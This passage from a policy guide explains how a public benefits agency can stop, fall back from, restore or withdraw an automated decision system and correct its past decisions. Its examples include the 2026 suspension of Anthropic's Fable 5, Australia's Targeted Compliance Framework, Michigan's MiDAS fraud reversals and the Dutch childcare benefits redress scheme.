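An organisation that rents its AI from another company shares control over when the system is withdrawn. The supplier can remove a model that the customer wants to keep, and can make it expensive for the customer to leave.

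Customers of the AI company Anthropic lost access to two models this way in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic's other models kept working, but it disabled these two for everyone to comply with the order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

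The government was concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Neither side claimed that the model was making bad decisions for customers, so a customer's own checks could not have predicted the suspension.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 was only three days old when it was suspended, and few organisations could have built a decision process around it. Suspending a model that customers had used for two years would probably have done more damage.

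If the invented agency's system had depended on such a model, the agency would have had to decide about 24,000 claims without it. With the checklist and the 40 caseworkers who proved ready in the drill, the queue would have grown by 1,200 claims a week, to about 2,900. The agency could have avoided this by testing an older model from the same supplier in advance. The two models might make the same errors, but that matters much less when the first model was working well before it became unavailable.

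Fable 5 was also different when it returned. According to Anthropic, a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claims about rent and wages should rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, but a customer that tested only Fable 5 could still receive some answers from Opus 4.8. Its error rate would then combine both models' errors.

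The agency should settle several points with a supplier before it signs.

| Subject | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Stopping | The agency can suspend the system at any time, without the supplier's consent and without paying for unused volume |
| Logs | The agency receives the input, the output, the time and the exact model version for every decision, and keeps its own copy |
| Planned retirement | At least six months' notice, with both models available for a comparison on the agency's own files |
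| Sudden suspension | Immediate notice with the reason, and access to a named older model where the law allows it |
| Changes and substitutes | No new version, filter or substitute model decides claims until the agency has tested it |
| Liability | The supplier contributes to the cost of correcting decisions if its fault caused the errors |

The agency needs its own logs because a claimant may appeal months after a refusal, and the vendor may not keep its data that long. Anthropic, for example, required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The organisation that makes a decision usually faces any legal claim over it. In Arkansas, the three plaintiffs sued state officials rather than Optum, and the state paid.

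A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, in which case it should prioritize the right to stop and the logs. No contract could have given Fable 5's customers six months' notice in June 2026, because the supplier itself got no notice.

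## Stopping the system, running the fallback and deciding on a return

When an authorised person orders a stop, the agency has to carry it out in its computers, letters and telephone service, usually within a day. Australia had trouble stopping software that penalised job seekers, and then spent two years preparing to switch parts of it back on.

The software runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the government introduced in July 2018. It follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense. People on unemployment payments have to look for work and attend appointments, and the framework penalises those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the software. Another agency, Services Australia, makes the payments. Contracted employment service providers deal with most job seekers and report any requirements those job seekers miss.

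A person who misses a requirement can receive a demerit point and have their payments temporarily held. If they collect five demerits within six months and two reviews find them able to meet the requirements, they enter a penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After a third, the payment ends, and they must reapply and go at least four weeks without it.

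### A law change that the software did not follow

Until April 2022, Australian law said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software. As soon as a Services Australia official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment. The officials didn't consider whether cancellation was appropriate either.

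This affected 964 people. Some of them might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but the cancellations were unlawful because no official had considered them.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations came at an even rate of about 36 a month, roughly 350 people lost their payments between the first warning and 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the first warning justified stopping the cancellations but thought the draft advice did.

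DEWR paused other parts of the framework over the following year. DEWR gave this position in early November 2026:

| Decision | Paused | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting with employment services within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation after someone loses a job through her own actions | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
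| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Payment hold for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |

### The switching procedure

The invented benefits agency could suspend the system in ten steps. Several overlap, and the first five should happen on the first day.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
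|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the decision to stop | Person who orders the stop | Within an hour |
| 2. Block new decisions from taking effect | Payments and letters teams | Within an hour |
| 3. Preserve logs and versions | IT staff and the supplier | Same day, before any repair |
| 4. Sort pending cases by urgency | Senior caseworkers | Same day |
| 5. Set interim outcomes | Owner of the service, with a lawyer | Same day |
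| 6. Tell those affected | Owner of the service | Next working day |
| 7. Start the fallback | Owner of the service | Next working day |
| 8. Verify that the stop holds | Risk team | Daily |
| 9. Monitor the fallback by the same measures | Risk team | Weekly at first, then monthly |
| 10. Set conditions for return | Head of risk | Within two weeks |

The record should state which decisions stop, from what time, why and on whose order. It should also list every other decision that might have the same fault. The 2022 amendment in Australia covered both cancellations and reductions, but DEWR paused reductions eight months after it paused cancellations.

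The block works best at the last point before a decision takes effect. If the agency only switches off the model, refusals already queued for printing will still go out. The block must also let existing payments continue, since a broader one could leave every claimant without money.

Australia's second pause shows what can happen when the block fails. DEWR's software counted the four-week period for reconnecting from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. The department paused cancellations of this type on 24 September 2024, but another 45 people lost their payments after the pause. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes, according to Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review the department had commissioned. Deloitte recommended a block between the two agencies to stop DEWR's software from sending Services Australia any type of cancellation the department had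 paused.

Staff have to preserve the evidence before anyone tries to repair the system. For the invented agency, this means keeping the model version, the rules and settings, every input and output, and a list of where each pending claim stood when the system stopped. A frozen copy of the system, with no connection to payments or letters, lets reviewers rerun old cases. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency should ask it in writing to keep that version available.

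Deloitte's reviewers lacked much of this. They had restricted access to older code, no full documentation of how the software reached its decisions and no way to check live data. They recommended that DEWR store copies of the working software so that it could return to an earlier version if a change went wrong. But such copies would not have removed the flaws present since 2018.

### Pending cases and the people behind them

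The most urgent cases are those where a decision is about to end a payment someone already receives. ACOSS (2024), the national council of Australian welfare organisations, told the responsible minister that a cancellation costs a person at least four weeks' income, plus up to four more weeks' while they reapply. At the lowest unemployment payment rate the Ombudsman quotes, A$715.10 a fortnight, eight weeks without payment is a loss of about A$2,860. Staff can prevent that loss by holding back one message on the first day.

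New claimants who can't buy food or may lose their homes come next, followed by everyone else in order of arrival. The order matters because even a small initial backlog can last for weeks. Suppose the agency suspends its system at the end of a working day. The agency is holding the 2,000 decisions the system made that day, and another 2,000 claims are waiting. The checklist can grant 70% of these 4,000 claims, leaving caseworkers with 1,200, or 600 hours of work.

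Under the suspension plan, the agency has only 200 spare hours a week, so it would need three weeks to clear this backlog with all sixty caseworkers at work. If calls from claimants take up 167 of those hours, as estimated earlier, it would need about 18 weeks. The 27 reserve staff have 810 hours a week between them and could clear it in their first week.

An interim outcome is what applies to each group until a decision arrives. Under the agency's fallback specification, existing claimants keep their payments and new claimants receive provisional ones after 10 working days. Staff should mark these payments as provisional in the file and in the letter. Otherwise, a claimant may believe she has won her case and be unprepared for a refusal.

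DEWR did not announce its July 2024 pause. It briefed the Ombudsman on the problem on 27 November and mentioned the pause the next day in a statistical release. When an agency does not announce a pause, people lose a reason to question earlier decisions, and it is harder to check that the cancellations have stopped. Job seekers and their advisers who know that an agency has stopped a certain type of cancellation can report one within hours if it still happens.

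The letter should tell the claimant that the agency has stopped using the system for these claims and why, when to expect a decision, whom to call in an emergency, and that she does not need to apply again. "Technical difficulties" would be a poor explanation if the system refused people unlawfully, because it would give them no reason to appeal.

Staff and contractors need separate instructions. When DEWR paused decisions about refused work, it told employment service providers to keep helping people and applying the rest of the framework. DEWR acknowledged that the change might affect how some people engaged with the services.

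On the first morning of the fallback, the agency should put ten urgent claims through the entire process, from opening the documents to making the payment. This lets staff find problems, such as a caseworker being unable to issue a letter, before they affect 600 claims.

### Checking that the stop holds

After a stop, the suspended system should make no new decisions, and sampling is a poor way to check that it has made none. Australia's framework covered about 641,000 people a month at the end of 2024. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the 45 people who lost their payments. A search of the payment records for every cancellation of the paused type would find all 45.

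The search should use the records of the agency or team that makes the payments, because the suspended system's log may be missing decisions that a separate program sent. It should run every day for at least as long as the longest deadline in the process. A four-week countdown that began the day before the September pause would not have ended until late October. DEWR has not said whether such countdowns caused the 45 cancellations, but a process with built-in delays carries this risk.

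After discovering the mistake, DEWR introduced daily manual checks. More than a year after the pause, DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* reported that the department was still strengthening its checks with Services Australia to make sure the pauses held.

The invented agency should also monitor the fallback by drawing the same monthly blind sample of 500 from its decisions and counting errors in the same way. It should report errors by the checklist and by caseworkers separately, because caseworkers receive the harder claims. If the sample contains 38 errors, the number that would lead the agency to restrict the AI system, it has to repair the fallback or move some claims to another route. A bad result for the fallback is not evidence that the suspended system has become safe.

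### When the fallback is to take no adverse decision

Nobody took over the paused decisions in Australia. DEWR changed its systems so that people no longer lost payments on those grounds. This was a default rather than a fallback route, but the first pause was still in place more than two years later.

A default like this is easy to maintain when the decision is a penalty. It needs no extra caseworkers, it starts immediately, and the person affected keeps her income while she waits. Under the same default, though, someone applying for a new benefit gets no money while she waits. The invented agency could therefore stop all decisions to end existing benefits, but it would still need its checklist, caseworkers and provisional payments for new claims.

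The Australian default also protected people only from the decisions that DEWR had paused. According to Deloitte, nearly 195,000 people had their payments put on hold in the last three months of 2024, after two types of cancellation had stopped. People who then failed to reconnect no longer had their payments cancelled, but the payments could stay on hold. In August 2025, ACOSS (2025) called for an end to the holds as well, and warned of homelessness and destitution.

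DEWR has partly answered this concern. In its October 2025 statement, it said that a large majority of people who had not reconnected reported having a job three months later, so many may have lost nothing when their payments ended. This is plausible, since people who find work have little reason to stay in touch. But a minority were still without work, and losing a payment harms them most.

A default that protects people from harm may also reduce the pressure to build a proper replacement. Only about 36 cancellations a month were for persistent failures. Two full-time staff could have handled nearly all of them, even at a full day per case, but the software had no step at which anyone could choose a different outcome.

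Adding that step has taken far longer than one would expect from the number of cases. In late 2025 the government announced $44 million to fix the framework's known problems, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance Program* (2026), an internal plan from April, estimated that the project on human decisions would finish at the end of June 2027.

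### The return in October 2026

On 4 August 2026 the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, announced a staged return. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* made the first stage conditional on further checks and system tests. On 19 October Duggan gave an update on the decision to go ahead, and DEWR confirmed that two types of decision resumed on 26 October: payment holds for refusing suitable work and cancellations for not reconnecting within four weeks.

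DEWR expects the remaining decisions to resume in early 2027. According to Duggan, they will return only with safeguards that include human involvement where the law requires discretion. In effect, the department is planning to restrict the software permanently for cancellations that require discretion.

DEWR corrected the dates in the four-week calculation and rewrote the notices. Before providers put someone's payment on hold, they must now declare that they are satisfied the person refused suitable work, and their staff must complete training before they can use the penalty functions. The department also cleared all recorded failures and lifted every active hold before the restart. It published a fact sheet and charts showing what would happen at each stage.

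Because of this fresh start, evidence about the resumed cancellations will be slow to arrive. A person has five business days to respond to a new failure before her payment goes on hold, and then four weeks to reconnect, so the first cancellations could not take effect until about the end of November. A lack of complaints in the first month would not be evidence that the cancellations were lawful.

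Repairing the software also does not correct the reports that providers feed into it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found DEWR's oversight of providers' decisions poor. The department accepted the recommendations. In August 2026 the Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* still objected that private providers could penalise people without oversight. The new declaration makes providers more accountable, but the same staff still judge whether someone had a good reason. An independent check of a random sample of their reports would be better evidence.

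### Conditions for return

The invented agency should write its conditions for return soon after the stop, before pressure from the backlog can weaken them.

The agency first has to find the cause of the failure, which may go beyond the code. In Australia, a bill changed "must" to "may" in the law behind automated cancellations. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia asked about the change in April 2021 and called a discussion "critically important", but DEWR replied that the bill was not meant to change existing processes. Correcting the software without changing how the two agencies handle new laws would have risked the same mistake with the next amendment. They have since agreed a protocol for consulting each other.

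Some of a machine-learning system's errors may be impossible to explain. If the fault was an unlawful rule, the agency should still insist on finding it. But if the system misreads too many payslips, the agency can accept an incomplete explanation, provided the repaired version performs well on new cases.

The agency should then test the repaired system on all 500 sampled files, not just the 30 that the old version got wrong. If the repaired system corrects all 30 but gets 10 of the other 470 wrong, about 200 people each week would receive a wrong decision that the old version would have got right.

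Something similar happened at DEWR. In August and September 2023, it released a fix for two defects that had affected 1,165 people. The fix introduced another defect, which had imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. Staff discovered it in February 2024. Deloitte attributed the new defect to the tangled code and to how the department followed its procedures for checking that a change had not broken anything else.

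The agency should also test the system on fresh claims, because developers may have adjusted it until it passed the old ones. It should require the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate to be below its 5% tolerance. The system would then pass with at most 15 errors in a sample of 500, or 36 in a sample of 1,000. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass either test only about 2% of the time. A good system with a 3% rate would pass the smaller test about 57% of the time and the larger one about 88%, which is a good reason to use 1,000 claims.

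This standard is deliberately much stricter than the threshold of 38 errors in 500 that triggers a restriction. A system should need stronger evidence to return than to stay in use, as the banks' trading desks do.

The fresh claims can come from parallel running, in which the fallback makes the real decisions and the system's answers have no effect. The block on the system's output has to stay in place throughout. During a suspension, parallel running adds little work. Of 1,000 random claims over four weeks, caseworkers would decide about 300 anyway, and reviewers could cover the other 700 within their weekly checks of the checklist if they decide them blind. If the system and staff disagreed on 100 claims, a senior reviewer would need another 50 hours to settle them.

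Neither Duggan's statement nor DEWR's list of improvements mentions parallel running or an error rate the software had to meet. Careful tests with known answers may be enough for a wrong date calculation, since the same dates always give the same result, but they would not be enough for a system that reads medical reports.

After the parallel run, the agency should bring the system back in stages:

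| Stage | What the system decides | Minimum time | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Nothing | 4 weeks | No more than 36 errors in 1,000 random claims |
| Small share | Grants among a random 10% of claims | 4 weeks | No unlawful or severely harmful decision, and no errors of the kind that caused the suspension |
| Grants only | Grants among all claims without foreign-language documents | 3 months | Fewer than 33 errors in each monthly sample of 500 |
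| Refusals | Refusals of a simple type that the law allows it to make | No fixed limit | Starts only if no more than 11 of 200 proposed refusals are wrong |

The small share limits the damage if the repair has failed. At a 16% error rate, the system would make at most 160 wrong decisions a week at that stage, compared with 1,600 if it decided every claim. Australia limited its return by type of decision, but within those types it applied the rules to everyone in the three affected employment programmes at once.

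A named person has to sign before each stage. At the agency, the head of risk signs and should record the test results, the remaining faults and the date of the next check. In Australia, the Secretary decides. Under DEWR's plan, the responsible officials first sign a checklist covering legal, technical and operational work, and each project has a named senior officer.

That plan also lists reactivating the paused decisions as one measure of success for the project on human decisions. People whose project succeeds only if the penalties return have a reason to judge the penalties ready to resume. The agency should define success as a lawful and accurate decision process, whether or not it includes the system.

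### When repeated suspension should become withdrawal

Under the trigger table, the agency withdraws a system that has not met the conditions for return within six months. By that standard, DEWR would have given up automated cancellations for persistent failures in January 2025.

Deloitte thought a full suspension of Australia's framework was unjustified. Three known defects had affected 1,326 people over five years, and Deloitte put the detected error rate below 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing. It also noted that the department has a legal duty to run the framework.

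The legal duty is a serious point, but the error rate is misleading. It is that low only if the errors are divided by every participant in every month, about 38 million cases, most of which involved no cancellation. The 1,326 people do not include the 964 whose payments the software cancelled without the required human judgement, a type of decision for which the process failed every time. An error in processing data is also rarely as serious as the loss of someone's income.

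Deloitte makes a better argument for withdrawal elsewhere. It found thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code and concluded that further changes would probably cause more wrong decisions. When each repair is likely to create new faults, suspending and repairing the system again is more dangerous than building a replacement.

The penalties are in an act of Parliament, so withdrawing the software would not abolish them. ACOSS wants the government to remove the whole framework, which is a political question. DEWR could have officials make these decisions instead of the software if it had enough trained staff.

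The agency should also withdraw a system that fails again from the same cause after passing the tests for return. The second failure shows that a system can pass the tests with the fault still present, so passing them again would prove little. If the new failure has a different cause, another suspension may be reasonable, but the agency should ask whether the system is still worth the effort.

For the invented agency, the restricted system may not be worth running. The current restriction takes up to 1,500 hours of caseworkers' time a week, and a full suspension with the checklist would take 1,600. The 1,500 hours include some claims counted twice, so the system might save 100 to 200 hours a week, worth $4,000 to $8,000. Running it costs $10,000 a week, at $1 per claim. If the system can never safely return to making refusals, and the checklist continues to perform well, the agency would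 save money by withdrawing the system.

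## Correcting the decisions already made

The system's past decisions stay in force after the agency withdraws it. If the system had run for a year, it would have refused 78,000 claims. If 27% of those refusals were wrong, as in the agency's sample, about 21,000 people would still be without money the agency owed them. Their files might still contain wages that the system misread, and caseworkers might treat an earlier refusal as a bad sign.

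To find these people, the agency needs a look-back, a search through past decisions for others affected by the same fault.

### Finding the affected decisions

The agency first has to define the fault, including which versions of the system had it and between which dates. The period should begin when the fault could first have occurred, which may be long before anyone complained. The definition should also cover decisions made by staff who had seen the system's answer, because they may have followed it.

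Some faults are easy to trace. For example, if the system counted an exempt disability allowance as income, the agency can run all 520,000 of the year's claims through a frozen copy of the system, once with the old rule and once with the correct one, and list every claim where the result changes.

Misread payslips are harder to trace, because nothing in the records shows which ones the system misread. A repaired version may give different results on some claims, and those are good places to start, but comparing the two versions won't reveal the errors they share. People therefore have to read the files, and the agency must decide how many files to review.

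Reviewing a sample of refusals shows roughly how many were wrong but corrects only the errors in that sample. Reopening all 78,000 would take 39,000 hours and cost about $1.56 million, or $75 for each wrong refusal corrected, well below the earlier figure of $2,000 for an average error. Even if a late correction repairs only half the harm, reopening a refusal is worth the $20 cost if the chance that it was wrong is above 2%.

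Sampling is more useful for deciding which refusals to leave closed. Suppose reviewers check 150 random refusals of people whose savings were far above the limit and find no errors. The true error rate in that group is then probably below 2%, and the agency can reasonably spend its time elsewhere. But if the system applied an unlawful rule, the agency should correct the decisions of everyone it can identify as affected, whatever the cost, rather than use sampling to leave some closed.

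Time may be a bigger problem than money. With the checklist running, the sixty caseworkers have about 200 spare hours a week, so they would need almost four years to reopen every refusal. The 27 reserve staff would cut that to about nine months. The agency should start with people who have no other income or face debt collection.

The sample also implies about 10,000 wrong grants over the year. Where the law allows, the agency should leave these alone unless the claimant gave false information, as with provisional payments.

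### Automatic correction and correction on request

The agency can reopen cases itself, or it can write to everyone affected and wait for them to ask. Writing to people costs less, but most may not reply. In the Medicare Advantage review, patients and providers appealed 18% of refusals. If the same share of the 78,000 asked, the agency would correct about 3,700 wrong refusals and miss 17,000. Even if the people who asked were twice as likely as average to have a good case, it would miss more than 13,000.

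Michigan shows how much an agency can find by reopening cases that nobody appealed. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of fraud using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that followed programmed rules and was not AI in the modern sense. The accusations led to penalties, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The cases date from October 2013 to August 2015, when the agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

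More than a year later, the agency finished re-examining 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that 2,571 people were due refunds totalling $5.4 million, an average of about $2,100 each.

The first review covered cases that MiDAS had handled alone. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, raised concerns about the rest, and in January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency extended the review to cases that MiDAS had flagged but staff had also worked on (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that by May the agency had reviewed about half of these cases and reversed roughly 44%.

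In August 2017, the agency announced the final results of its review of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press (2017). MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) adds that MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of the cases automatically and the agency reversed 85% of those. The widely quoted 93% therefore applies only to the first batch, not to every automatic decision.

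A reversal doesn't show that the person was entitled to every payment, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake without committing fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work under political pressure, and independent reviewers might have reached somewhat different figures. But 44,000 reversals among people who had not appealed are very strong evidence against treating a failure to appeal as acceptance of the decision.

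Correction on request is useful when the agency's records are incomplete. A payslip may be missing from the file, or only the claimant may know that she lost her home after a refusal. The agency should correct whatever it can from its own records and write to people only for missing information. If someone doesn't reply, it should decide on the evidence it has instead of closing the case.

### Paying and restoring

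A refund is often the smaller part of the remedy. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, as of May 2017, the state owed refunds in only 13% of the fraud cases it had reversed since widening the review. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. For people who had paid nothing, the correction mattered because it cancelled a debt and removed a finding of fraud.

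Other bodies may have acted on the wrong decision. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, almost two years after it stopped the automatic decisions. At the invented agency, a wrong refusal could have led a landlord to begin an eviction or another department to stop free school meals. The agency should list everyone who received its decision, send them the correction and ask them to review what they did because of the original decision.

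Refunds also don't compensate people for the damage the lost money caused. In 2015, people whom MiDAS had accused sued the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, saying it had seized their pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process. The state settled only after Dana Nessel became attorney general in 2019. In announcing the settlement, her department said "this error" had harmed the accused.

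### Redress in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how long compensation can take when people have to apply and each case needs its own assessment. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. From 2013 to 2019 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials did much of the harm themselves, for instance by stopping benefits without looking at the individual case. Parents can get compensation whether or not the model selected them, so the figures below do not measure its error rate.

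By April 2021, 31,325 parents had applied for redress. The finance ministry's progress report, Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), gives the position on 31 December 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied | 69,577 |
| Assessments completed, including parents who waived the full one | 69,218 |
| Parents recognised as wronged | 43,753 |
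| Average award at this stage | About €40,400 |
| Objections received, for all schemes | 19,903 |
| Objections closed | 11,200 |

Each parent first had a quick check, then a full assessment in which a caseworker examined the records for every year and listened to the parent's account. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, were recognised only at the full assessment. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after being rejected at the quick check, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded. An agency that uses a quick check to save time should use it only to approve people, not to reject them.

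The minimum award is €30,000, and parents who lost more can claim additional damages. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so. State secretary Sandra Palmen wrote in a letter to parliament dated 3 July (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026) that the committee originally responsible for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. The government is moving the waiting parents to two faster routes and wants to compensate everyone financially by the end of 2027.

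It may well miss that date. One of the routes, run by a foundation called SGH, was closing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to close at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At 300 a month, it would close about 4,600 by the end of 2027, but it already had around 7,250 in July. The other route is an online service that pays standard amounts and can make an offer within a month. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, where they can tell their story, which suggests that many people accused of fraud care more about being heard than about being paid quickly.

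The government has also been criticised for overpaying. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The dispute is partly about missing records. Officials had recognised some parents as eligible because there was no proof that the tax authority had written to them before stopping their benefit. Palmen replied that the mailing records now available show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. Finding out who was overpaid would mean repeating every full assessment, and she refused to put parents through that.

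Her position is defensible, because the government had promised that recognised parents would keep their money. It also means neither side can establish how many awards were mistaken. An organisation that wants to pay quickly should accept some overpayment and say so from the start. Otherwise, a later dispute about accuracy may frighten the people it has already compensated.

Money can't reverse all the effects of the accusations. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that courts had removed more than 3,500 children from affected families since 2005, and a later estimate puts the number at almost 5,000. Only about 5% of the children have returned. An official committee concluded in 2025 that the affair had played a large part in many of the removals, through debt and the stress that debt caused at home.

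Youth services and courts made the decisions to remove children separately, so correcting the benefit decision did not reopen them. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* reports that the University of Groningen has had a plan to reassess the files since 2022, but the government has not approved it. Reassessment might not bring a child home after ten years in a foster family, but she could still learn from it whether her removal was justified.

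### How old errors reach new decisions

Wrong figures can remain in claimants' files after a rollback, and old errors can also persist after a switch to caseworkers. If a claimant applies again and her file is marked "refused: income too high", a caseworker may look for reasons to confirm that decision, and she could get the same answer even though the system is no longer in use.

In Michigan, the two sets of August 2017 figures imply that the agency reversed about 44% of the cases that staff had helped MiDAS decide. Staff may have trusted the computer's flag, or they may have made the same mistakes for other reasons. The reversal rate was about half the rate for fully automatic cases, so staff involvement may have helped, unless staff received different kinds of cases.

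Errors in the agency's past decisions can do even more harm when a supplier trains a replacement model on them. A model that reproduces every past decision will appear 100% accurate when tested against them, although about 27% of the refusals it learned from were wrong. The supplier needs corrected decisions for both training and testing.

The clearest account of contamination comes from Bangladesh, where many students take A levels set by UK exam boards. In 2020 the boards used a grading algorithm, then dropped it and fell back on teachers' grades, as England did. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers about what happened.

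The algorithm needed every student in a subject ranked without ties, so teachers had to separate students they considered equally good. It also needed grades based on past work, but many schools had kept few records because only the final exam had mattered. Some schools therefore set online mock exams made from old papers, and some students copied from the published answer keys.

When the boards dropped the algorithm on 17 August, they kept the grades that teachers had produced for it, and nobody graded the students again. Every teacher Ehsan and colleagues asked said they would have graded differently if they hadn't had to rank students. The new grades still reflected the data the algorithm had required, even though they no longer depended on its calculation.

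All 33 students ended up with the same grade or a higher one, so the fallback helped them. We can't tell from the interviews how many grades the ranking changed, or by how much. The interviews began about a year after the events, and in the second round the researchers introduced the idea of an "algorithmic imprint" and asked interviewees to reflect on it, which may have encouraged the interviewees to see one. The chain of events is still convincing, because teachers shared emails confirming that the boards had required the ranking.

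The invented agency can measure this kind of contamination. It could take 400 new claims from people the system once refused, hide the old refusal in a random half of the files, and have caseworkers decide all 400 claims. If they refused 30% of the claims with the old refusal visible and 20% of those with it hidden, the gap would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18. That would be good evidence that the old refusals were still influencing new decisions, and the agency should hide the old refusals from caseworkers until it has checked them.

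### A protocol for what remains

*AI Debris*, cited earlier on lost expertise, also offers a way to check for such leftovers. Frimpong divides what remains after a withdrawal into six kinds of "debris" and gives a test question for each. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to the invented agency.

| Kind of debris | Test question | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if it never harmed them? | Eligible people don't apply because they expect a refusal |
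| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | The service owner has left and nobody runs the look-back |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | New caseworkers have never weighed evidence themselves |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Misread wages remain in claimants' files |
| Procedure | Does the workflow still assume that the system's output exists? | A form can't go forward without a risk score |
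| Equity | Are particular people still bearing unresolved harm? | Wrongly refused claimants have not received arrears |

The paper proposes a protocol with steps numbered 0 to 12. The organisation defines what triggers a withdrawal, preserves the system's outputs and logs, and documents what the system was for and how staff really used it. It reviews incidents and near misses, then checks for each kind of debris. It then gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, repairs records and procedures, tells the public what changed, and records the lessons. For every step, the paper lists evidence an auditor could ask to see, such as decision logs or a closure report on redress.

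Nobody has tested this proposal in the field. One of its two illustrations, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, provides almost no evidence of debris. Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so that part of the argument rests on inference. The other illustration, the Dutch affair, provides much better evidence of lasting harm, though officials and a strict benefits policy caused much of that harm.

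The order of the steps is also a weakness, because redress is step 8, after five rounds of review and assessment. A claimant who can't pay her rent shouldn't have to wait while the agency studies its workflows, so the agency should begin redress as soon as it has preserved the records.

The paper itself raises a more basic objection. An organisation whose system has failed has good reason to avoid assigning blame, because the evidence could cost it money in court and damage its reputation. Yet following the protocol means writing down what went wrong and naming someone responsible. Doing so honestly also puts the organisation at a disadvantage to less candid competitors.

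Frimpong proposes that someone outside the organisation impose the protocol. A regulator could make it a condition of a licence, or a large buyer such as a government could write it into contracts, so that an organisation would lose more by refusing to document a failure than by documenting it. Frimpong also calls for legal protection for organisations and staff who report failures in good faith, as in aviation, where people report incidents partly because the rules shield them from some penalties. Without that protection, Frimpong argues, only organisations with little to hide would adopt the protocol.

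This answer is plausible for a supplier that needs government contracts. It works less well when the government agency itself failed, because the agency won't cancel its own contract. A court, an ombudsman or a parliament would have to enforce the protocol, and in Michigan the review was widened only after pressure from a member of Congress.

Legal protection also needs limits. If an agency could avoid paying compensation by reporting its failure early, the claimants it wrongly refused would bear the loss. The protection should cover the caseworker who reports a fault and the manager who records it accurately, but the agency should remain liable for the arrears.
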